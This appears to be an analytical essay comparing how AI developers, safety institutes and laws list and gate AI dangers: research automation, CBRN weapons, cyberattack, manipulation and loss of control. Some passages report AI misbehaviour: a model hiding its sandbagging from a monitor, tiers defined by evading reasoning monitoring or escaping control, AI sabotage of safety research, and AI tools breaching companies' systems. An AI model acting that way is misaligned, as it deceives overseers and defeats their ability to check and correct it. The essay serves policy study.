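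Anthropic still tracks the main worry behind the old threshold, although the change can look like moving a line that its models were about to cross. Anthropic had said that the danger at the entry level came mostly from sabotage by AI systems inside the company, and sabotage now has its own threshold. But Anthropic has lost an early warning about the speed of research. It accepts that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards.

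Google has separate levels for acceleration and automation. A model reaches the first when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has become substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the second when it can fully automate the work of any team at Google that is trying to improve AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost as the team. "Any team" presumably means every such team, which would make the test close to Anthropic's. The test would be much easier to meet if automating a single team were enough.

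The acceleration level describes something that has already happened, so a new model can't reach it until people have used the model and research has sped up. Anthropic's version also counts a doubling that the company expects. Google partly makes up for the delay by setting alert thresholds somewhat below its critical levels to give itself time to prepare.

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches the Critical threshold if it can fully automate AI research. Evidence of this could be an agent that outperforms human research scientists, or a full generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

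| Developer | Test based on researchers' work | Test based on speed of progress | Cost condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Replaces all research scientists and engineers | Double the normal rate | Within a factor of five |
| Google | Automates any team improving AI capabilities | "Substantially accelerating", with no figure | About the same as the team |
| OpenAI, High | Equals a mid-career engineer for every researcher | None | None |
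| OpenAI, Critical | Outperforms human research scientists | Five times the 2024 rate, for several months | None |

An AI model could make a company's researchers much more productive while limited computing power keeps progress at its old pace. That model could be High by OpenAI's test without crossing Anthropic's threshold or either of Google's. An agent that could replace every researcher at four times their cost would cross Anthropic's threshold but would probably be too expensive to count under Google's automation level.

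The difference now matters in practice. According to the system card as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released to outsiders at High for self-improvement, while Sol, released with it, fell short. Mowshowitz gave OpenAI credit for admitting this. But the rating doesn't mean that Astra has doubled the pace of AI progress, or that OpenAI could do without its researchers. A reader who interpreted the rating by Anthropic's threshold would think Astra more advanced than OpenAI had claimed.

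All three tests are also hard for outsiders to check, since much of the evidence is inside the company. Google says that for most dangers it must allow for attackers who work harder than its own testers to draw out a model's abilities. But it doesn't expect anyone to put significantly more effort than Google into automating AI research, so it may judge this category partly by its own progress. That is a reasonable way to get better evidence than a test score, but outsiders would need Google's internal records to dispute the result.

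Other companies define the category differently from these three. Amazon lists automated AI research by itself, while Microsoft includes it in a broader category called advanced autonomy. METR still counts the two as agreeing in its table.

### The same weapon, with different attackers

Companies agree more widely on biology than on any other category, but they differ on who they expect to use a model and what they compare the model with.

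Google's main CBRN threshold concerns people with low to medium resources, and Google has no separate critical level for a well-funded group of experts. Anthropic has one, which it rewrote in May 2026. A model now reaches it if it can substitute for one of the few hundred or so leading specialists whom a team would otherwise have to recruit to design and use a new weapon. Anthropic assumes the team has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, and the threshold covers only weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. The earlier version that METR compared described help for the weapons programs of states with moderate resources.

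METR's excerpts from the other frameworks describe more kinds of attackers. G42 is concerned about people with only introductory experience in biology, and about the design of new, much more damaging weapons. Meta describes three outcomes, from small groups with little skill making known weapons of medium impact to groups with extensive resources developing new agents faster.

OpenAI and Microsoft both have High and Critical levels, but they define them differently. Microsoft rates a model High if it gives an expert meaningful help to develop and deliver a new CBRN threat. OpenAI counts help for an expert with a new threat only under Critical, and only if the threat is highly dangerous. A model that helped an expert make a new but fairly weak chemical weapon could therefore be High at Microsoft and meet neither of OpenAI's definitions. Microsoft also has Low and Medium levels, which OpenAI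 dropped in 2025.

The baseline for measuring uplift matters as much as the attacker. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Google compares it with a world without generative AI. For new weapons, Anthropic suggests a world with only the best AI models of 2023. These baselines are all fixed, whereas Meta considers whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of its threat scenarios, so a model could stay below the threshold if a rival's model already offers similar help.

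The cyberattack category has a similar problem. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines a Critical model as one that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Testers can observe most of that. A model reaches Google's threshold if it helps with "high impact cyber attacks" enough to cause additional expected harm at a severe scale. Judging this also requires estimating how many attackers would use the model and how well defenders would respond. Google might therefore get the same test results for Astra as OpenAI but reach a different conclusion.

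The two companies also disagree about how to respond. Google recommends security designed to prevent theft by insiders and by well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state. It accepts that states might want a model with such skills, but thinks automated defenses and social adaptation make stronger, more costly security unnecessary. OpenAI required its strictest security for all work involving Astra, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

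### How much a gate can hold back

Some of the arrangements described as "gated" are much stronger than others. Anthropic's have changed the most. Under its earlier policies, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its models at an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The current version lists what Anthropic plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry should do in separate columns, and the company says it can't commit to following the second by itself. It reasons that if careful developers paused while careless ones went ahead, the careless ones would set the pace and the world might end up less safe.

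Anthropic makes a fairly firm commitment on known chemical and biological weapons. It says it will keep or improve its existing protections, which include filters on what users can get from a model, restricted access to unfiltered versions and defenses against theft. For new weapons, it will extend these protections to more uses.

Its promises to delay a model are much narrower. They apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated research, which Anthropic has found the hardest threshold to define. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will delay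 as needed to match those measures. Anthropic expects that it often won't know enough about its competitors to tell whether either situation applies. It remains free to pause in other circumstances.

Google has kept a more conventional rule that it must judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing a model that has reached a threshold. The required misuse safeguards apply only to outside release, so Google can keep developing the model and using it internally, subject to its security rules. For AI research automation, high-risk internal use also needs approval.

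Google may also conclude that releasing a model adds little risk if a competitor has already released an equally capable one with weaker safeguards. It may accept lower security if the benefits of openly releasing a model outweigh the risks. OpenAI may also lower its requirements after a rival's release, under the conditions in its framework. All three companies can therefore relax at least some safeguards in response to competitors, so the safeguards for a category that all three gate could weaken at all three together.

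OpenAI has also begun to apply safeguards that don't depend on a category. In August 2026 it paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful results) on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments and monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer. The company now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools for any model at least as capable as its Sol models, whether or not the model has crossed a threshold in biology, cyberattack or self-improvement.

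This monitoring takes a lot of computing power, roughly 20% of what the monitored models use to run. When the system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI concluded that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" its current framework, and plans to revise the framework accordingly.

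## What do governments test for, and what do their laws list?

Governments have their own lists of dangers. Safety institutes use them to decide what to test, usually with the developer's agreement and without any power to stop a release. Legislators use them to decide which dangers a developer must assess and report on. The UK institute and the European Union both include manipulation, while the White House built its 2026 testing program around hacking. Among the developers, only Google has a threshold for manipulation.

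### The UK institute's wider list

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), then called the AI Safety Institute, began testing models in November 2023. Its research agenda, published in May 2025, has six risk areas: cyber misuse, dual-use science (mainly chemical and biological dangers), criminal misuse, autonomous systems, human influence and societal resilience. Few developers' frameworks have anything like the areas on criminal misuse, human influence and societal resilience. Criminal misuse includes fraud and child sexual abuse imagery. Human influence covers how models persuade people or make them dependent, and societal resilience covers what could go wrong as institutions and whole populations come to rely on AI.

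In December 2025 the AI Security Institute published its first public overview, covering two years of results. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) gives the main subjects as cybersecurity, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behavior, safeguards and human influence. Safeguards differ from the other subjects because the institute is testing a developer's protections rather than a model's abilities. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models could complete apprentice-level hacking tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024, and performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. The hacking figure is already dated, since nine months later OpenAI released a model that it rated Critical in cybersecurity.

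An institute can keep a longer list of categories than a developer partly because it doesn't have to decide whether to release a model. AISI is not a regulator, so it can't block a release over its results in any category. It can study emotional dependence on chatbots for years before anyone agrees how much is too much, whereas a developer that makes release depend on a category needs a threshold and a plan for when a model crosses it.

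In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the UK technology secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would be renamed the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office. In *Our 2025 year in review*, its director, Adam Beaumont, wrote that its mission had "sharpened and accelerated".

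The institute's work changed less than one might expect from its new name. It kept studying human influence, including through experiments on persuasion, and models that act by themselves. In 2026 it tested GPT-6 Astra for abilities that would help it evade monitoring, which only a few developers treat as grounds for restricting a model. The topic it most clearly dropped was bias, which few developers' frameworks cover either.

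### The US center and its three names

The American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that people had used national security to justify "censorship and regulations". According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the center would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

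The list is probably short largely because of the word "demonstrable". A tester can show today that a model finds flaws in software or can explain why an experiment failed, but not that people will lose control of some future model, a danger the statement does not mention. The statement mentions "malign foreign influence" only in connection with adversaries' AI systems, which the center was also to check for backdoors. An American model that was unusually good at manipulating people would not clearly fall within the center's remit.

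CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements. It signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continue on renegotiated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Developers often give CAISI versions with weaker safeguards or none, which is useful because testers can't tell whether a model that refuses a question could have answered it.

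The public now sees less of this work. In June 2026, after reports that CAISI had received orders to stop publishing its findings, Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let it keep publishing. His letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026) praised CAISI's public reports on Chinese models, including its research on security flaws in DeepSeek's models. By November, CAISI had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader, according to an Associated Press story (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). CAISI's budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's.

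By October the center had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The mission on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page opens in nearly the same words as the 2025 statement, with "SI" in place of "AI". A change in who directs the center may matter more. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. Some critics told the Associated Press that the center might soften its findings to suit the industry, while others hoped it would gain influence and money.

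The center still issues testing methods and has commented on at least one foreign model. NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring uplift, and has published an item on GLM-5.3, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that in October the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a test meant to help agencies judge the chemical risks of AI models, through a partnership with the center. Outsiders depend largely on developers' own system cards to learn how American models did on the center's tests.

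### How secrets and mandates shape the list

Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of a danger that is hard for a company to test. OpenAI argues in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet new laws, that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context". It also mentions physical obstacles, such as getting fissile material and specialized equipment. A company can pay virologists to write questions about failed experiments, but weapon designers can't lawfully share secret designs with it.

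The US government can bring AI testers together with people who hold classified information. In November 2024 its AI Safety Institute formed the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. The first members included the National Security Agency (NSA), the National Institutes of Health, and the Energy Department with ten of its national laboratories. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The taskforce covers nuclear and radiological security, biology, chemistry, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

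Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have no threshold for conventional military capabilities. A defense department has clear reasons to care how much a model would help a foreign army, but it may also want that help for its own forces, which makes it harder to treat these capabilities only as a danger.

Developers can also work with agencies directly. Since 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for the nuclear stockpile, has assessed Anthropic's models. The two later built a classifier, a program that flags worrying conversations about nuclear technology. Models may therefore still be tested for nuclear risks even when a company gives nuclear weapons a lower rank in its framework. But much of the evidence stays secret, so outsiders have little basis for judging whether the danger deserves that rank.

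Secrecy has an even larger role in the program that President Trump ordered on June 2, 2026. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), requires agencies to develop classified tests for advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, which the government helps choose. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or clearance for model releases.

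Only hacking ability counts toward designation as a covered frontier model. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen would not qualify if it was mediocre at hacking.

This narrow definition fits the mandates of the agencies that the order puts in charge: the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. NIST has only a consulting role. The three lead agencies all have good reasons to worry about hackers, and none focuses mainly on biological weapons. It is hard to say whether the choice of agencies narrowed the definition or an administration already worried about hacking chose them for that reason. But with these agencies in charge, there is no obvious one to push for covering dangers outside their expertise.

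A White House official announced on August 3 that the government's voluntary AI safety tests were final, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. The official did not immediately explain what the government would measure or how it would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). More than a month later, the White House still had not published the testing framework (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The NSA wanted access to "all" AI models, but its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

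In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no qualified outsider can catch a mistake. Liu proposes independent assessment by federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers' money. Independent assessment would take more time and make the measurements easier to trust, but it would not add any dangers to the list.

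The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out other possible gaps. Major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the problems. The report also describes a continuing shift from AI safety, such as making models act on human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from cyberattack. It mentions in passing that the administration had gone beyond voluntary testing by requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities.

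### Joint tests and other countries' lists

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members include the US, the UK, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Kenya. Its first joint test covered academic knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages. In another, institutes checked whether safeguards held up in ten languages, using requests involving privacy, crime and intellectual property. A third, in 2025, tested AI agents and covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity.

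Apart from the cybersecurity work, little of this overlaps with the developers' short list. Testing in several languages suits such a group, because a model that refuses in English may not refuse in Malay or Kiswahili, and the members can compare results without exchanging secrets. Joint tests of biological or nuclear knowledge would be much harder to arrange among so many governments.

National lists outside the UK and US also tend to include everyday harms. The evaluation guide from Japan's institute covers toxic output, misinformation, fairness and privacy, alongside misuse and security. Singapore's guidance for testing AI applications covers false answers, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to malicious prompts. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, sets safety duties for models trained with very large amounts of computing power and also regulates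 "high-impact" uses in areas such as health care and hiring.

Chinese government documents list both political content and several of the catastrophic risks that Western developers track. A 2024 technical standard for generative AI services lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values" and going on to discrimination and commercial wrongdoing. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from September 2025, also covers loss of control and the misuse of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

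### What the laws name

The European Union has the broadest of the lists with legal backing. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and a code of practice from July 2025 describes how they can do so. A company that signs the code must always consider four risks:

- CBRN attacks or accidents
- loss of control
- cyber offence, meaning large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
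- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of people's behavior or beliefs, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions

The code does not list autonomous replication or AI research automation separately, but treats both as possible sources of loss of control. A company that had dropped replication from its own framework would therefore have to consider it again, although it could give replication little weight under that heading.

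Signatories must also search for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The code's examples include major accidents, harm to public mental health, environmental damage and the concentration of power. Hardly any developer's framework mentions these. But the company does the searching and decides whether a risk it finds is systemic, so the search may not add any risks to its list.

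California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and has a closed definition. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

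- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something else without it that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

The thresholds are far lower than the ones OpenAI uses to define severe harm in its Preparedness Framework, but the list of conduct excludes many harms that would meet them. If a model taught someone to build a conventional bomb that killed 60 people, that would not count, because the bomb was not a CBRN weapon. A $2 billion attack by a hacker who closely directed a model might also fall outside the definition, because a human was overseeing the work. A million small frauds would not count unless they formed one incident. Election manipulation is not on the list.

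SB 53 treats hacking mainly as something a model does by itself, whereas most developers' cyber thresholds also cover helping human attackers. A developer that used the statute as its only list would probably have a narrower cyber category than it does now.

New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025 with a different casualty threshold, 100 people killed or seriously injured, and the same $1 billion threshold for damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The act adds little to the list of dangers, but its shorter deadline for reporting safety incidents is useful. Developers would have 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The law was due to take effect at the start of 2027.

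The order on cyber testing was the main federal measure of 2026. When the Congressional Research Service reviewed it in July, only proposed legislation would have required testing models before release. In September, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, according to the Associated Press, but the administration has not explained how it will monitor them.

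| List | Biological and chemical weapons | Nuclear and radiological weapons | Cyberattack | Loss of control | Harmful manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Yes | Not named | Yes | As autonomous behavior | As human influence |
| US center, 2025 statement | Yes | Not named | Yes | Not named | Only from adversaries' systems |
| TRAINS Taskforce | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not named | Not named |
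| Executive Order 14409 | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| EU code of practice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Yes | Without human oversight | Yes | No |

### A second set of company documents

Anthropic and OpenAI could have rewritten their existing frameworks to satisfy these laws. Each wrote a second document instead.

Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. The framework covers cyber offense, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI systems, and loss of control, and it uses a tiered system to judge models in these categories. The company intended its Responsible Scaling Policy to remain voluntary and to reflect what it thought best, even where this differed from the law.

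OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework followed in May 2026 and addresses both California's and the EU's rules. It uses the EU code's four categories, in similar words, and takes its figures for severe harm and its list of crimes a model might commit from SB 53. It mentions 50 "fatalities" but omits serious injuries, which SB 53 also counts.

| Danger | Anthropic's own policy | Anthropic's compliance framework, as announced | OpenAI's own framework | OpenAI's compliance framework |
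|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Threshold | Covered | Threshold | Tiers |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No threshold | Covered | Monitored | Covered, but no specific tiers |
| Cyberattack | No threshold | Covered | Threshold | Tiers |
| AI research automation | Threshold | Not named | Threshold | Within loss of control |
| Loss of control | Sabotage threshold | Covered | Monitored | Exploratory tiers |
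| Harmful manipulation | Absent | Not named | Studied outside it | Covered, but no specific tiers |

The new document adds almost nothing on biology. OpenAI's Tiers 2 and 3 repeat the definitions of High and Critical from its Preparedness Framework. The lowest tier covers models that offer minimal advantage over public information or minor help to experts.

The legal document goes furthest beyond the voluntary one on loss of control. A model at Tier 1 can finish complex tasks but falls short of expert humans, and it deceives only in narrow situations when someone prompts it to. At Tier 2, it matches an expert on long, complex work and can reliably evade various detection methods, including monitoring of its written reasoning. At Tier 3, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out its escape from human control. One example of Tier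 3 behavior is acquiring resources while people actively try to stop the model, which brings back part of the old replication category.

Astra may already meet part of Tier 2, because it could usually hide its sandbagging from a monitor when testers told it to. However, one experiment is not a "variety of evaluation methods". OpenAI also calls the tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement, and does not attach a particular set of safeguards to each. Reaching Tier 2 would therefore have less definite consequences than a High rating in biology.

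OpenAI's approach to harmful manipulation is also exploratory and relies mostly on monitoring after release. The EU code calls for measurable tiers for all four of its named risks, but OpenAI has not published any for harmful manipulation. The public document summarizes one that OpenAI maintains for the EU, which may contain more.

California's SB 53 gives these documents legal force but specifies little of their content. A large developer must publish a framework, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a false statement about compliance. But no official has to approve the framework, and the law doesn't define how much risk is too much. Anthropic welcomed SB 53 because companies' safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly" under it, though a company can still drop a commitment if it publishes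 the change and the reasons.

Having two documents also lets a company leave some commitments out of the one that the law requires it to follow. Anthropic's strongest commitments to delay a model depend on its threshold for automated AI research, which is in the voluntary policy. OpenAI also keeps its Preparedness Framework separate for practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". A company may be more willing to experiment with a demanding rule if a mistake won't bring a lawsuit, but keeping the rule in a voluntary policy also makes it easier to back out. SB 53 also forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so a company could still break the law by misrepresenting a voluntary policy, but not simply by weakening it.

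The EU has more power to challenge a company's judgment. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined, but the AI Act's duties apply to every provider of a model with systemic risk. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the code, a company should go ahead with a model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable, and OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risks are too high. On paper, this makes loss of control and harmful manipulation grounds for OpenAI to hold back a release, although its own framework doesn't make release depend on either risk. OpenAI first makes that decision itself, by "holistic judgment", but it must document its reasons, and the Commission can ask to see them and disagree.

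## By what rules does a risk get on or off the list?

Legislators can add a danger to their list by vote. Developers need another way to choose, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each published theirs. At OpenAI, a risk must meet every criterion on a checklist to become a gated category. Anthropic weighs several considerations. Google starts from a severe harm and works back to the abilities a model would need to cause it.

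OpenAI and Anthropic had lists well before they published these rules. OpenAI chose its first categories in 2023 and published the checklist in April 2025. The same document demoted nuclear weapons and autonomous replication and moved persuasion out of the framework. Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023 and set out its current criteria in an appendix to its February 2026 *Risk Report*. The companies may have used the rules to make their lists, or they may have written the rules to describe choices they had already made. The rules matter either way, because the next proposed risk will have to meet them.

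### Three ways to choose

OpenAI gates a risk that meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a causal path from the ability to a severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** The harm could meet the framework's definition of severe harm, for example by killing thousands of people.
- **Net new:** Nobody could bring about the same outcome without frontier AI, using the tools of, say, 2021.
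- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** People feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because nobody has a feasible remedy.

A risk that fails one of these can still become a Research Category.

Anthropic argues that it will develop better safeguards by concentrating on a few risks than by dividing its effort among many. It prioritizes risks that are both highly damaging and highly likely. One way to weigh the two together is to calculate expected damage, by multiplying the size of each possible harm by its probability and adding up the results. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths comes to 1,000 expected deaths, and so does a one-in-ten chance of 10,000 deaths. Anthropic sometimes makes rough estimates of this kind and sometimes reasons informally, but the appendix contains no estimates.

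Anthropic also wants AI to have a clear role in creating the risk, beyond what other technologies and background conditions contribute. It compares each scenario with history, and gives lower priority to attacks that have been rare or not very damaging unless it has specific reasons to expect AI to change the pattern. It also considers whether work on one threat would help with others, and how hard it would be to spot the threat early and respond. It favors prevention more strongly when it expects less warning.

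Anthropic's case for including sabotage by AI systems depends on indirect damage. A model that tampered with safety research might not hurt anyone directly, but it could make a later global catastrophe more likely. Anthropic is most concerned about sabotage that would raise the chance of such a catastrophe by half or more. If the catastrophe has probability *p* and would do damage *D*, its expected damage is *pD*, and raising the probability by half adds 0.5*pD*. Anthropic also expects that working on sabotage now will prepare it for other threats on its list.

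Google identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then defines each critical level as the minimum set of abilities a model would need to follow one of them. It draws on its own risk taxonomies, its experts and outside research to find these paths. It has no published checklist for choosing among them, and says only that it picked the areas where early research suggested serious risks were most likely to arise. Its choices are harder to dispute than OpenAI's because a critic has to argue about what was foreseeable, instead of showing that a missing risk meets one of OpenAI's criteria.

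### What the rules screen out

OpenAI's measurability criterion favors harms that depend on a task testers can set. Testers can give a model access to a vulnerable computer and see whether it breaks in, but they have no comparable test for whether people will lose important skills over ten years of relying on a model. If OpenAI applied the criterion strictly, even biological risks might not meet it, because most biology tests are questions about laboratory work that an attacker would have to carry out.

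The "instantaneous" criterion excludes many harms that build up slowly. Suppose a popular chatbot gave subtly bad medical advice that killed 100 people a week. It would kill about 5,200 people in a year, which is severe by OpenAI's definition. But the deaths would be gradual, and the company could stop them by correcting the model, so the risk would probably fail the last item on the checklist. A slow harm can still qualify if nobody can stop or reverse it.

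OpenAI's "net new" criterion is looser than it sounds. An outcome counts as new if existing tools could not produce it at the same scale, for the same cost, or when used by the same kind of person. A familiar crime such as fraud might therefore qualify if someone could target every household in a country for a few thousand dollars.

Anthropic's comparison with history makes it harder to list dangers that have never happened. Terrorists have rarely used biological weapons and have never caused anything close to the damage of COVID-19, and automated AI research has no real precedent. Both risks are on Anthropic's list, so they must depend on the exception for cases where AI is likely to change the historical pattern. The exception is sensible, but it requires specific reasons, and a neglected danger may not have been studied closely enough for anyone to supply them.

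The requirement that AI play a clear role is hard to meet for harms with many causes. A rise in unemployment, for example, could also come from a recession or a change in trade, so it would be hard to attribute to AI even if AI were the largest cause. Anthropic studies AI's effects on jobs through a separate project, its Economic Index.

Giving extra credit to work that also helps with other threats favors dangers similar to the ones a company already works on. Anthropic plans to protect against new biological weapons by extending the filters it built for known ones, so adding the new ones takes fairly little extra work. A danger that needed entirely different experts and tools would get less credit, even if it were just as severe.

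### Nuclear and radiological weapons

A model that helped a small group build a nuclear bomb would contribute to a severe, immediate and new harm. OpenAI still keeps nuclear weapons off its gated list, mainly because building them requires classified expertise and fissile material.

The secrecy argument is weaker than it looks, because a company could set a threshold without ever seeing the test questions. A model would reach the threshold when government assessors concluded that the model would significantly help a weapons builder. OpenAI's criterion lets the company adopt other people's tests, and the National Nuclear Security Administration already assesses Anthropic's models. OpenAI has a partial version of this approach, since it would strengthen safeguards in consultation with the government if a model showed this ability. The argument from physical obstacles is stronger, because those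 obstacles make the harm less likely however well a model answers.

The arguments for leaving nuclear weapons off the gated list, that they are hard to build and hard to test for, are much weaker for radiological weapons. A "dirty bomb" scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, so it needs no fissile material or secret warhead design. OpenAI calls radiological weapons a related but distinct risk, and prioritizes nuclear weapons because it expects that risk to be much more severe. Radiological weapons may therefore be missing from the list because they do too little damage.

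Anthropic dropped its nuclear and radiological thresholds in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its policy. In the announcement, Anthropic explained why it had separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, but did not discuss nuclear weapons. The appendix on criteria doesn't mention them either. Anthropic's criteria could justify the change, since the physical obstacles make an attack less likely and no terrorist has ever set off a nuclear weapon. But a large enough potential harm could outweigh both points, and nobody outside Anthropic can check whether it does without the company's estimates. Google's method led it to keep all four kinds of weapon in its CBRN category.

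### Cyberattack

Hacking fits OpenAI's checklist much better. Testers can measure it directly, the damage can be immediate, and a model can work at a scale that human hackers can't match. OpenAI also argues that a model that was good at hacking and could act by itself for long periods might get past the company's monitoring and sandboxes (closed environments for running models safely), which would weaken the company's protection against every other risk. Anthropic uses very similar reasoning to include sabotage, but it has no threshold for cyberattack.

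In 2024 Anthropic couldn't decide where to put such a threshold. Its February 2026 appendix mentions cyberattacks as a subject for its threat-intelligence researchers, who study how attackers use its models. Anthropic defends the short list with its general argument for concentrating on a few risks, and gives no specific reason for leaving out hacking. Its definition of a catastrophic risk may help explain the choice, because the examples are existential threats and "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and most cyberattacks are far less severe than either.

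Watching real attackers has some advantages over testing. In its *Threat Intelligence Report* (September 2026), Anthropic tried to measure how much AI had added to the speed, scale and depth of actual attacks, which no question set can do. But the evidence comes only after someone has misused a model, so this approach is adequate only if the early attacks are small enough to learn from. Under Anthropic's own criteria, early warning is a reason to rely less on prevention, and cyberattacks probably do give more warning than a pandemic would.

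Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), called it "odd, even now" to leave cyber risks out of the core threat models in Anthropic's August report. He understood the argument that hacking alone might not be catastrophic enough, but thought Anthropic needed to deal with it in practice. The security blog ai.rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), pointed out that offensive hacking had no chapter or formal rating in the report, yet had changed it more than anything else had. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic had raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

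Treating hacking as part of misalignment covers only some of the danger. The misalignment category concerns models that do damage on their own, and none of Anthropic's thresholds covers people who use a model for cyberattacks. The company does watch for such people, and it tested Claude Mythos 5 against both its voluntary policy and its legal compliance framework, which covers cyberattacks. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic also delayed general release of a model over its hacking ability until new safeguards were ready, although no threshold required this.

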